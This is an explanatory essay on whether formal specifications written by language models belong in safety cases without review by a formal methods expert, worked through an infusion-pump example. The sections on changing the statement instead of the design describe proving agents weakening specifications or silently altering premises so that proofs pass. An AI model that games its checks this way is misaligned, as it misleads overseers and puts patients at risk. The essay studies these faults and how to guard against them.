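# Should formal specifications written by language models be accepted in safety cases without review by a formal methods expert?

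## Safety cases, formal specifications and what a checked proof shows

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The manufacturer of a medical pump or a driverless car might write one to persuade a regulator and to check whether its own engineers can defend the design. The practice developed in response to industrial disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

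Some of the evidence in a safety case can be mathematical. Engineers take a requirement, which is a sentence in ordinary language about what the system must do, and restate it as a formal specification in a language precise enough for a computer to reason about. A program called a verifier then uses proof or exhaustive search to check whether a design or a piece of code satisfies the specification. Writing formal specifications used to take a specialist, but a language model can now produce one from a line of English in moments. Neither generating a specification nor checking a system against it establishes that the specification means what the requirement meant. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide whether a safety case may rest on a machine-written specification that no formal methods expert has read.

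### From a hazard to a safety claim

Official definitions of a safety case differ little. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, which comes from a defence standard, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a specific application and operating environment. BSI's *safety case* (2023), the British standards body's entry for automated vehicles, uses "acceptably safe" instead of "safe" because no argument can show that a risk is zero.

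The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, gives a more practical account in its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps. In the guidance, a claim is a statement about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence can be test data, analysis, observed facts or expert opinion. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence is adequate for the claim, and the FDA also wants it to cover how much confidence the evidence deserves. A broad claim such as "This pump is safe for hospital use" rests on narrower claims about particular hazards, which rest on still narrower ones, down to claims an engineer can test or prove.

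An infusion pump pushes fluid, often a drug, into a patient at a controlled rate. One hazard on the FDA's list is air in the infusion line, which can follow from careless priming (filling the tube with fluid before use) or from a loose connection. Air that reaches the bloodstream can cause an embolism, which the guidance lists among the injuries a pump can inflict. Suppose, then, that a manufacturer adopts this invented requirement:

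*When the pump detects air in the line, it stops within 1 second and stays stopped until a clinician resets it.*

Real documents contain similar requirements. *Open PCA Pump Requirements* (2020), which specifies a pump that lets patients give themselves extra doses of pain relief, requires the pump to detect air in the line and sets the pump rate to "off" under the air-in-line alarm.

Engineers identify the hazard and choose the requirement to control it. A person or a language model translates the requirement into a formal specification, and a verifier proves that the pump's control software satisfies that specification. The safety case cites the proof as evidence that the software stops the pump when the sensor detects air. This claim supports the broader claim that the manufacturer has dealt adequately with the hazard of air in the line. The proof does not establish whether one second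 is fast enough to protect a patient, which is a question for doctors and engineers, or whether the formula means the same as the English requirement, which depends on the translation.

Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, followed this process by hand, starting from safety requirements and a reference design that the FDA had published. These experts turned only 20 of the 97 requirements into logical formulas, and verified all 20 against a model of the design. They could have formalised another 23, but the reference design lacked the detail to check them against. They judged the remaining 54 impossible to formalise. Engineers could still check 31 of those on the finished device (for instance, that each log entry carries a date and time), but the other 23 were vague or concerned the pump's surroundings.

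### Turning a requirement into a formula

A specification for a program that takes an input and returns an answer usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each of them. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of searching a sorted list for a number k. The program must return the first position of k, or −1 if k is absent. The precondition is that the list is sorted. The postcondition is that either the returned position holds k and no earlier position does, or the program returned −1 and k is not in the list.

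A pump has no single answer to return. It runs for hours and reacts to events, so its specification has to describe what happens when, and engineers use temporal logic for that. The building blocks are statements that are true or false at each moment. Three suffice here: *air* (the pump's sensor reports air), *stopped* (the pump is not pumping) and *reset* (a clinician presses the reset button). The usual connectives join them: ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not", → for "if … then". The temporal operators are these:

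- G p ("globally"): p holds now and at every later moment.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later moment. With a time bound, F[0,1] p means that p holds at some moment between now and one second from now.
- p W q ("weak until"): p holds at every moment until q first holds. If q never comes, p holds forever.

With these the requirement becomes:

`G(air → F[0,1](stopped ∧ (stopped W reset)))`

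The formula requires that whenever the sensor reports air, the pump must be stopped within one second and then stay stopped until a reset. It uses the weak form of "until", which does not require the reset to happen. Under the ordinary form, written U, a pump that stopped and stayed stopped would still violate the rule if no clinician ever reset it.

To write such a formula, a language model imitates examples and infers what the basic statements are, what triggers the required behavior, and how the operators nest. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models a prompt containing two example requirements with their formulas, followed by a new requirement. They also asked the models to explain briefly which phrase had become which part of the formula.

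Other researchers build more tooling around the model. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes VeriMed, a system for medical devices. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 (newer models exist) 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine and a fixed list of 85 variables to express them with. If the solver rejected the output as malformed, the system returned the error message to the model for another try, up to five times. This loop removes syntax errors, but it doesn't check whether the output means the same thing as the requirement. When a sentence has two readings, the model tends to choose the one that was most common in its training data, as Hall and Eiers point out, and the output doesn't show that it made a choice.

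### Faithful, too weak, too strong, vacuous

A specification is faithful if it allows exactly the behaviour that its requirement allows. Agarwal and colleagues write this as R_F = R_I, where R_I is the set of input-output pairs that the informal requirement allows and R_F is the set that the formal specification allows. For a pump, each member of these sets is a whole history of when the sensor reported air, when the pump was stopped and when someone pressed reset.

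A formula is too weak if it allows some history that the requirement forbids, and a dangerous pump can then pass. It is too strong if it excludes some history that the requirement permits, and a good pump can then fail. A formula can have both faults. Researchers often use "sound" and "complete" to describe the absence of these faults, but they give the words conflicting meanings. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it is not too weak, while Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls it sound if it is not too strong.

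The pump formula shows how little it takes. Every version below is grammatical, and a tired reader could take most of them for the original. In the first, the trigger has picked up an extra condition:

`G((air ∧ alarm) → F[0,1](stopped ∧ (stopped W reset)))`

A pump that detects a bubble, fails to raise the alarm and keeps pumping satisfies this formula. The FDA lists failure to alarm as a separate hazard, with causes ranging from a dead speaker to a wrongly set threshold. The patient most needs the pump to stop when the alarm fails, but the formula doesn't require it to. A table of alarms and pump rates in *Open PCA Pump Requirements* ties the pump's "off" setting to the alarm, so a model working from that table could easily make the mistake of putting the alarm in the trigger.

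Newcomb and Ochoa found a similar error in the output of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. The requirement was that operators may manually override a mode except under two named conditions. The model's formula amounted to "if the mode is active and neither condition holds, then override is permitted". An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so when one of the forbidden conditions holds, the formula is true even if override is permitted. The formula therefore omits the prohibition, which was the point of the requirement.

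Dropping the time bound gives:

`G(air → F(stopped ∧ (stopped W reset)))`

Any pump that eventually stops now passes, even one that drives the bubble into the patient and keeps running until the drug reservoir is empty before it halts and waits for a clinician. Watching a running pump could never show a breach, because the pump might still stop later.

Losing the "until reset" part leaves:

`G(air → F[0,1] stopped)`

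This formula allows the pump to pause for a tenth of a second and start again, because *air* becomes false once the bubble has moved past the sensor. Sometimes the notation itself makes this kind of loss of meaning unavoidable. The logic in which Hall and Eiers encode their dialysis requirements describes only the machine's current state, and they acknowledge that it can only approximate a phrase such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped".

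The next deletion looks like harmless tidying, since "stopped W reset" already contains the word "stopped":

`G(air → F[0,1](stopped W reset))`

But "stopped W reset" is true whenever *reset* is true, whether or not the pump has stopped. Suppose a clinician presses the button half a second after the sensor reports air, perhaps to clear some other alert. The formula is then satisfied even if the pump never stopped. The full formula would still require the pump to stop before the one-second limit.

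An added assumption can do more harm than any of these deletions. Verifiers let engineers state assumptions about the world around the device, and one of them might be that the line never contains air:

`G(¬air) → G(air → F[0,1](stopped ∧ (stopped W reset)))`

Every pump satisfies this specification, including one with no air sensor and no means of stopping. Such a specification is vacuous, meaning that it holds only because the condition that would trigger its requirement never arises or because someone has assumed it away. The cause is usually less obvious than this. Hall and Eiers's set of dialysis requirements includes one that the machine must stop the blood pump if venous pressure falls below a lower limit, and another that venous pressure always stays at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If both are in one model, the emergency stop can never trigger. This is harmless if engineers establish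 the pressure margin separately, but if the proof assumes the margin, nobody has checked the stop. Kim and colleagues guarded against this kind of problem by verifying their pump against a simulated environment that could send any input at any time.

The same fault occurs in mathematics. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, who gave a translation model called Kimina the deliberately false step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). Kimina's formal version declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable.

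Errors run in the other direction too. Take away F[0,1] and the formula demands an instant stop:

`G(air → (stopped ∧ (stopped W reset)))`

A good pump whose motor takes 0.3 seconds to halt now fails the specification. This is usually the safer kind of mistake, because the proof fails and someone investigates. But if a simplified model of the pump assumed that motors halt instantly, the proof would succeed without showing that the pump on the ward is safe.

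People also narrow requirements when they formalize them by hand. One of the FDA's generic requirements was that the pump should give no normal bolus (an extra dose) while an alarm is active. The formula that Kim and colleagues print for this requirement rules out a bolus request only during the unknown-drug alarm. Unless other formulas covered the remaining alarms, a pump that accepted a request during an empty-reservoir alarm would have passed the check.

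### Why a strict precondition makes a weak specification

Preconditions can be confusing because one that is too strict makes the specification as a whole too weak. In the list-searching example, one of the faulty specifications that Agarwal and colleagues present has a precondition that the list be strictly increasing, with no repeats. That excludes the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, which the requirement allows.

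A successful proof for a program p covers only the inputs that satisfy the precondition, guaranteeing that (x, p(x)) is in R_F for every x in the domain of R_F. The textbook binary search looks at the middle of the list and stops at any match. In a strictly increasing list the only match is also the first, so this program can be proved to satisfy the specification. But when it searches the excluded list for 20, it returns position 2 (counting from zero) instead of the correct position, 1. A safety case depends on which programs can pass, and the strict precondition lets more of them pass. The specification seems too strong if one compares only the sets of pairs, because R_F has lost some legitimate members.

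The opposite error is a precondition that checks only the list's length and so allows unsorted lists. This makes the specification too strong. A binary search that works on every sorted list would fail the proof, because the specification would also require it to work on unsorted ones.

A looser postcondition makes a weaker specification. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4, a model now several generations old, wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. It required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The fix was to change "if" to "if and only if", so that everything in both lists must also appear in the result.

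In the pump formula, everything to the left of the first arrow works like a precondition. Adding "∧ alarm" there reduces the set of situations in which the pump has to meet the requirement, and assuming that air never occurs leaves no such situations. A reader checking such a formula should therefore be suspicious of extra conditions on the left, even if they look prudent, and of missing conditions on the right.

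### The gap between intent and specification

A checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for the verification company Runtime Verification, point out that this leaves open whether the formal model matches the real code and whether the specification captures what people wanted. More mathematics can help show that the model matches the code. Engineers can derive the model from the source code by mechanical translation and prove the translator correct, as CompCert's developers did for their compiler.

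A verifier cannot answer the second question, because it compares one formal text with another, and the requirement is an English sentence written for a purpose. An engineer could write a second formula to represent the intent and prove it equivalent to the first, but the proof would show only that the two formulas agree. Both could misstate the requirement in the same way, and the second would need the same scrutiny as the first. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which attached machine-checked proofs to 500 real programming tasks, states that no guarantee can establish that a specification matches informal intent. It instead tests specifications against correct and incorrect programs, to see whether they accept the correct ones and reject the others. When Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic has newer models) wrote its own specifications, the usual fault was that they constrained only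 part of the required behaviour, as in the pump example.

The intended meaning of a requirement may also be undecided until somebody asks about it. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, by Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, lists ambiguity first among the obstacles, and the dialysis requirements contain a small, clear example. The machine must react to 0.2 mL of air when the flow is "0 to 200 mL/min" and to 0.3 mL when it is "200 to 400", so both limits apply at exactly 200. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked for several independent translations, and they disagreed at exactly that point. The text doesn't show which limit was meant, so someone who knows the machine has to decide.

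The word *air* in the pump formula leaves more decisions of this sort unstated. The University of Minnesota's *Infusion Pump Requirements* (2012) limits both the total volume of bubbles that may reach the patient in a given time and the size of any one bubble. The formula sets neither limit. It starts from the sensor's report, so a pump still satisfies it when the sensor misses a bubble. The formula is faithful to its requirement, which covers only air that the pump detects, but the safety case needs other evidence that the sensor works.

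Whether the formula offered above is faithful depends on how the requirement is read. A pump that stops after 0.2 seconds, restarts by itself at 0.4 and stops for good at 0.9 satisfies the formula, because only the lasting stop has to begin within the second. If "stops within 1 second and stays stopped" means that the first stop must be the last, the formula is slightly too weak. The right reading depends on how much air a pump can push in half a second and whether that amount could hurt anyone. That is a question for a domain expert, who knows the pump and its hazards but may have no experience with temporal logic.

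Evidence can still address this gap. A single history that the requirement forbids but the formula allows proves that a specification is unfaithful. Passing tests for such histories is weaker evidence that it is faithful, because nobody has the full set R_I to test against. Agarwal and colleagues call their own test-based evaluation an approximation for that reason. A safety case can include evidence short of proof; the FDA's scheme, for example, admits test data and expert opinion. But the step from requirement to specification needs its own evidence, and the dispute is over whether a formal methods expert has to supply it.

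## The case for requiring independent expert review

The case for compulsory review draws on people who verify software for a living, on safety researchers and on critics of AI-written proofs. Put together, it runs like this:

1. An unfaithful specification undermines every proof built on it.
2. The verifier cannot reveal the fault, because it never sees the requirement.
3. A model that writes the specification, the code and the proof can make one mistake in all three.
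4. An agent rewarded for finishing a proof gains by weakening the statement it has to prove.
5. A safety case needs a named person who can answer for its assumptions, and a model cannot be that person.

Before a safety case relies on a specification written by a language model, someone who can read the notation and had no part in producing the specification should check it against the requirement.

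### What a successful proof is worth

Rozier (2016) applies the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to verification and describes engineers using one set of specifications throughout a project to generate tests, run simulations and monitor the finished system. This saves work, but an error in the specifications can then affect every stage. If engineers reused the pump formula whose trigger had the extra condition "∧ alarm", tests generated from it would not check whether the pump stops when the alarm is silent. A monitor built from it would report nothing while a pump with a dead speaker pushed air into a patient. The safety case would then cite a proof, a test report and a monitoring log that agreed with each other but shared the same error.

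Strictly, this premise holds only for specifications that are too weak, because a design that satisfies a specification whose only flaw is that it is too strong still meets the requirement.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in the assurance of critical systems, write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that engineers must show that the specifications are right for the requirements ("intent"), that the implementation is right for the specifications ("correctness"), and that anything in the implementation that no requirement called for is harmless ("innocuity"). A verifier's proof is evidence of correctness, but it often isn't even weak evidence of intent.

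An earlier paper helps to show why. Evidence *e* supports a claim *c* only if it is more likely to turn up when *c* is true than when *c* is false, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give a popular measure of this:

`(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))`

The result is positive for strong evidence, near zero for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Let *c* be "this specification is faithful" and *e* be "the verifier accepted the proof". Suppose (the figures are invented) that proofs succeed for 80% of faithful specifications and 95% of those that are too weak. The rate is higher for weak ones because any design that satisfies a formula also satisfies a weakened version of it. If we compare only these two possibilities, the measure is (0.80 − 0.95) / (0.80 + 0.95), or about −0.09, so the successful proof counts slightly against the specification.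 Specifications that are too strong have the opposite effect, since they make proofs fail. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements to numbers here, and only the sign matters for this argument.

### One misreading, repeated

When one engineer writes the pump's code and another writes its specification, the proof compares two people's readings of the requirement. If either has misread it, the proof will often fail and somebody will investigate. If each independently misreads one requirement in ten, both will misread about one in a hundred, and the proof will usually catch those too unless their mistakes match. If a single model writes both the code and the specification from one reading, the rate of undetected mistakes can rise towards one in ten.

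*Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) points out that an agent can write the code, the tests and the explanation in one conversation, which leaves a person to decide whether the tests check the right things. Tolmach and Klaus raise a similar concern about proofs in a response to Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code. Cherny had reported that Claude Opus 5.5 formalised one of the company's own software kits and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news, but they worry about "vibe-formalization", in which proofs rely on unchecked models of the code and unreviewed specifications. Even when this method finds real bugs, a proof that none remain is only as good as the specification.

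In one article, employees of a company that sells specification expertise note that before anyone can prove anything about a queue shared by several processes, somebody has to decide which property matters, whether memory can run out and which operations other processes can interrupt. They think these decisions are now the bottleneck because proofs have become easy to produce. They have a commercial reason to say so, but their supporting examples come from academic benchmarks. One team asked Claude (the article gives no version) to specify how Etcd, a distributed database, implements a protocol called Raft. The answer was essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check and had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, specifications scored near 100% for syntax and about 46% for conformance to the real code. Those specifications describe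 what code does, so the 46% doesn't measure how well models capture requirements. But the Etcd case does show a model reproducing a familiar specification instead of describing the actual system, and a model could do the same with a requirement that resembles a well-known one.

Asking a second model to check the first helps less if the two tend to make the same errors. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, raises this concern about models with shared training data.

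### Changing the statement instead of the design

After a failed proof, an agent can change the proof, the code or the specification. If the code is wrong, changing the proof won't help. Fixing the code may be hard, while adding an assumption to the specification takes one line. Suppose a pump controller restarts the motor once a bubble has passed the sensor, and the verifier returns this sequence of events as a counterexample. The agent could repair the controller, or it could delete "until reset" from the formula, and the proof would succeed. Tolmach and Klaus argue that an agent rewarded for completed proofs has an incentive to change the specification.

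This can happen without the agent intending any deception. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a common loop like the one in VeriMed, except that the model receives the verification tool's counterexamples as well as its error messages. They present the tool as a guard on the model, and it is one when it finds a syntax error or a contradiction in the formula. But when the tool finds that the design violates the formula, the loop has the model rewrite the formula rather than the design. Since the loop stops at the first version that passes, it will tend to favour weak formulas.

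The direct evidence for the effect of rewards is more limited. Tolmach and Klaus rely on the Kimina example, in which an impossible premise made a false statement provable. In the benchmark's tests, every fine-tuned translation model made silent corrections of this sort, and the problem was worst in the models that did best on correct statements. But Kimina's task was translation, with no proof to finish, so the result shows that models alter statements without disclosing it, but not how much a reward for finished proofs adds. A developer can also reduce the risk that a proving agent alters the specification by finalizing it before the agent starts and denying the agent permission to edit it. Review would then have to catch only the faults that were in the specification from the start.

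### Keles on the volume of verified software

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, distinguishes the parts of a verification that a machine can check from the parts that people have to trust. The proofs need no outside review, but the definitions, the model of the system being verified and the prover itself are hard to check, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the result. Testing supports a more modest claim, that a particular failure exists, but it produces a bug report that a person can read and understand.

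One remedy is to make proofs depend on fewer trusted components. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. Proofs about compiled code do not require a model of the programming language or trust in the compiler. Keles approves of this approach but notes that the proofs still depend on models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program, both of which need their own validation.

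The field's older landmark results earned trust because proofs took so much work that researchers staked their reputations on them, and because other specialists reviewed the results and built on them. Those specialists still found bugs. Tolmach and Klaus mention seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, whose specification took experts years. By contrast, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the output of Anthropic's project in its title. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes working with collaborators to formalise a theorem about fluid flow in roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what reputation and peer review can vet.

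Keles proposes that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have verified, listing what they proved and what they merely trusted. Such disclosure is a milder demand than compulsory review by an outside expert, but the two complement each other, since someone competent has to judge whether the list is complete.

The volume argument is also weaker for a safety case than for open-source software in general. Nobody needs to read 180 million lines of proof if a machine has checked them. The expert needs to read only the requirements, formulas and definitions, and one device can have few of these. Reading all of Kim and colleagues' pump formulas closely would take an expert only days. An expert would have much more to read if a company regenerated its specifications with every software update.

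### Someone who can answer for the assumptions

Safety engineers have long complained that safety cases are hard to write. Bloomfield thinks some of the difficulty is useful, because people come to understand a system by struggling to explain why it is safe. Bloomfield's talk cites the UK's nuclear safety principles, under which a safety case is a way of showing understanding. A company can sensibly automate the production of a safety case that is merely a document, but generating it may defeat the purpose if it is supposed to show that somebody understands the reactor. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), from NASA's Langley Research Center, similarly argues that the hard part is the thinking, which remains even if the writing is automated.

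Expert review matters most for assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby say that identifying what engineers have assumed about a system's environment is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the undertaking. In the dialysis example, a proof might rest on an assumed margin in venous pressure. A regulator who asks where that margin comes from, and what happens when it fails, needs an answer from a person who knew about the assumption and accepted it. Gavran (2026) writes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that AI agents "leave a hole in our understanding of the programs they write". An unread specification leaves a similar hole in our understanding.

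However, the need for accountability supports requiring understanding more than it supports requiring independence. The person who answers for a pump's assumptions would normally work for its manufacturer and might well be the engineer who prompted the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call such people "risk owners" and want better tools to help them understand hazards. An outside reviewer can challenge a risk owner, but would lose their independence by taking over the job. The manufacturer therefore needs its own person who understands the formula, and should also bring in an outside reviewer because of the danger of repeated mistakes and the pull towards weaker statements.

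A formally complete safety case can also lack substance. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) recalls the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft, after which an independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

### Degrees of independence

A second person on the same team can catch many slips, such as a missing time bound, because they have not already persuaded themselves that the formula is right. But colleagues share habits and deadlines. If everyone on the team believes that the alarm always sounds when the sensor detects air, the second person may read "air ∧ alarm" and see nothing wrong.

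A separate team within the company has its own manager and may not share the developers' assumptions. It can delay a release without asking the developers, but it still works for a company that wants to sell the pump.

A separate organisation removes more of that pressure if the developer doesn't control its budget. In *IV&V Assurance Case Design for Artemis II*, Whitman, Amoroso and colleagues describe NASA's programme for checking mission software as technically, managerially and financially independent, and say it reports to the agency's Office of Safety and Mission Assurance. This means the checkers form their own view of the problem, decide what to examine, and don't depend on the developers for money.

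Bloomfield and Rushby regard competent, diligent external reviewers as a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that they usually appear only periodically and towards the end, when changes are expensive. In US aviation, company engineers approved by the Federal Aviation Administration do much of the oversight of aircraft software. Rushby concedes that this looks like a fox guarding a henhouse, but gives the defence that insiders may know the system far better than outsiders and that there are more of them.

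It isn't obvious who produced a generated specification. The engineer who prompted the model didn't write the formula, but did choose the prompt's wording and examples and has probably read the model's explanation. If that engineer served as the independent reviewer, they would miss any misunderstanding that began in the prompt.

An independent reviewer may also lack the necessary expertise. A cardiologist at another hospital could be independent of the pump's manufacturer and still not notice that "stopped W reset" is true whenever someone presses reset. A formal methods expert on the development team would see this quickly, but might share the team's belief about the alarm. A rule that requires review only by a formal methods expert leaves out the domain expert, who knows how much air is dangerous.

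### Why single out generated specifications?

People write wrong specifications too. *IronSpec*, a framework for testing specifications, helped find ten specification bugs across six real-world codebases that had already passed verification. If people with good reason to be careful make these mistakes, a rule that applies only to language models needs further justification.

One reason to require expert review may be that a model's wrong formulas can look as polished as its right ones. A beginner who misuses the "until" operator will probably make other visible mistakes that put the reader on guard. Lehman writes in *LLMs Are BS* that models blend true and false statements seamlessly. A formula leaves little room for persuasive prose, but it often comes with an explanation that can be persuasive. Speed also matters, because an agent can deliver a large change while people are still reviewing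 the last one, as Eisele notes.

The missing rationale is a real difference between engineers and models. An engineer can usually say why a formula has a particular condition, or admit to having forgotten, whereas a model asked a month later may give a reasonable explanation that has nothing to do with how the condition got there. A company can reduce this difference by keeping the prompts, drafts and rejected versions. Imitation is less specific to models, because a specification derived from existing code will count the code's bugs as correct behavior whether a person or a model writes it.

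These look like differences of degree, and they make a better case for reviewing all safety-critical specifications than for a special rule for those written by machines. Rushby notes that aviation guidance already requires some checks to be done "with independence" from the development team. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, warn against unwarranted rejection of language-model tools in safety engineering as well as over-reliance on them. Bloomfield expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, may one day have to justify not using it.

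### Which premises need evidence

Because of how verification works, a proof inherits the faults of its specification, and a verifier can't compare a formula with an English sentence it was never given. Requiring a named person to take responsibility is a rule that regulators can adopt or decline. It is an empirical question how often a model repeats the same misreading in specification and code, and how much rewards weaken the statements it proves.

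The conclusion also depends on an empirical premise missing from the list, that expert reviewers catch enough of the faults. In the measure of evidence, let *e* now stand for "the expert approved the specification". If experts approve 95% of faithful specifications and 40% of unfaithful ones, the measure is about 0.41, which is useful support. If they approve 90% of the unfaithful ones, it falls to about 0.03, and their approval provides almost no support.

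Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, eight of which described some test of efficacy, and found no evidence of an ability that would carry over to a full safety argument in any domain. They insist that humans supervise the output, but they also say that supervising is a different task from writing, that nobody knows how well people do it, and that automation may tempt people to cut corners. Their subject is the argument of a safety case, though, and only four of the 14 works concerned turning parts of it into formal language. A specification may be easier to supervise, since a reviewer can test a formula against particular histories and get a definite answer.

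Bloomfield and Rushby have a related concern about automation bias, in which people either ignore an automated system or trust it completely. They are describing operators who supervise a running system and may have seconds to react. A reviewer has more time, but can still fall into the habit of approving.

Bloomfield reports an experiment that is the closest these researchers come to measuring specifications. Gemini Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since surpassed, translated 285 claims from real safety cases into logical statements and then back into English. The wording matched for 101 claims, and the meaning survived for another 148. The remaining 36, about 13%, lost or changed their meaning. For example, "Socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became just "complexities". The logical language allowed only a subject, a verb and an object, so a richer one might have preserved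 more. But the method can also miss errors. If the model wrongly turns a phrase about a threat assessment into a statement that the assessment is adequate, the English version will repeat "adequate" and may look correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby want any AI-based checker to be demonstrably more reliable than the system it monitors. It seems fair to ask for similar evidence about human reviewers before requiring their approval.

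## The case against a blanket requirement, and the alternatives proposed

Critics of compulsory review can accept that language models write unfaithful specifications and still oppose the rule. Formal methods experts are scarce, and a blanket rule would spend their time on routine formulas as well as dangerous ones. It might also lead some manufacturers to give up on formal analysis. Under a lighter rule, a safety case could rely on any specification that passes demanding automated checks, domain experts could review specifications with the help of plain-language restatements and examples, or formal methods experts could read only the most important specifications and a sample of the rest.

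### Where expert time goes

Formal verification has been rare mainly because it took so much skilled work. Anthropic says it has historically required years of expert effort, too much for most real projects. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, even experts often need ten times as long to formalise a proof as to write it by hand.

Language models have shortened the time formal verification takes. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind the proof language Lean, reports that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified part of Move, a language for smart contracts, in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (newer models exist) repaired proofs and handled routine cases in the 39,000-line project, while Sergey supplied the new proof strategies.

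Supporters of mandatory review can also use these figures to support their case. The figures mostly measure the effort of proving, and an expert who saves four months on proofs has more time to read specifications. But easier proofs also attract people who have no expert to call on. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* looks forward to many more people using theorem provers without needing experts, although its author still had to guide Claude Code throughout. If that happens, a growing share of specifications will come from people who cannot read them, and experts could become scarcer relative to the work even if their number grows.

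Writing specifications is still slow, even for specialists. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes building a small logic solver by writing only the specifications and leaving the code and proofs to an AI agent. Spiwack has a doctorate in the field but got the main invariant wrong. This invariant, a condition that must hold throughout the program's run, was about 50 lines long. The project went faster than writing a program and its proof by hand, but no faster than writing only the program. Spiwack, whose company sells such services, concludes that a project needs expertise in specification as well as in programming.

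This story also gives some support for having a second reader. Spiwack found the gaps in the invariant through rounds of slow and failed proofs. Such mistakes usually come to light this way because the proof needs the invariant. Proof attempts don't expose a top-level requirement that is too weak, because the weakness makes the proof easier.

### Millions of lines of proof

AI agents now produce proofs too long for anyone to read. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, worked together on 123 open-source libraries, starting from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library unusual inputs to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input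 of up to 64 MB could make the compiled program fail. A binary of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a guarantee that, when started from any of the 239 entry points, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The guarantee holds within a model of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment. An expert who read all 239 specifications would probably learn little after the first few, since they all require the same thing of different code. The expert's time would be better spent on one careful review of the conversion method and of what each test exercises.

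Supporters of mandatory review can answer that few safety requirements repeat like this. "Does not crash" means the same for an image decoder as for an XML parser, but "stops within 1 second and stays stopped" applies to one kind of device. Freedom from crashes is also a weak guarantee, since an XML parser that never crashes could still lose half of every document. A pump manufacturer could usefully cite a proof of it for the hazard of software crashing during an infusion, but the air-in-line requirement would need a separate formula and someone to check it.

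Signal's encryption code is more like the pump, because its security goals are specific to it. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the code's core protections down to machine instructions. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, explain that an agent guided by people writes the specifications in Lean, and other agents search for proofs on their own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, confirms that it proves the approved specification, so a proving agent can't get a proof accepted by weakening the specification.

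The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof ("over three million" in the announcement). The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, consisting of specifications and a formal description of the processor's behaviour. If one person read 100 lines an hour, a speed chosen for illustration, the trusted part would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, and the proofs would take more than 30 years.

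*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab, 2026) reports that humans reviewed every specification, that the agents flagged about 1% of the proof for human attention, and that the project took four weeks. This supports the case for review, since DeepMind was able to include it in the largest published effort of this kind on a specific protocol. A critic can fairly reply that Google employs specialists whom a small pump manufacturer could not hire.

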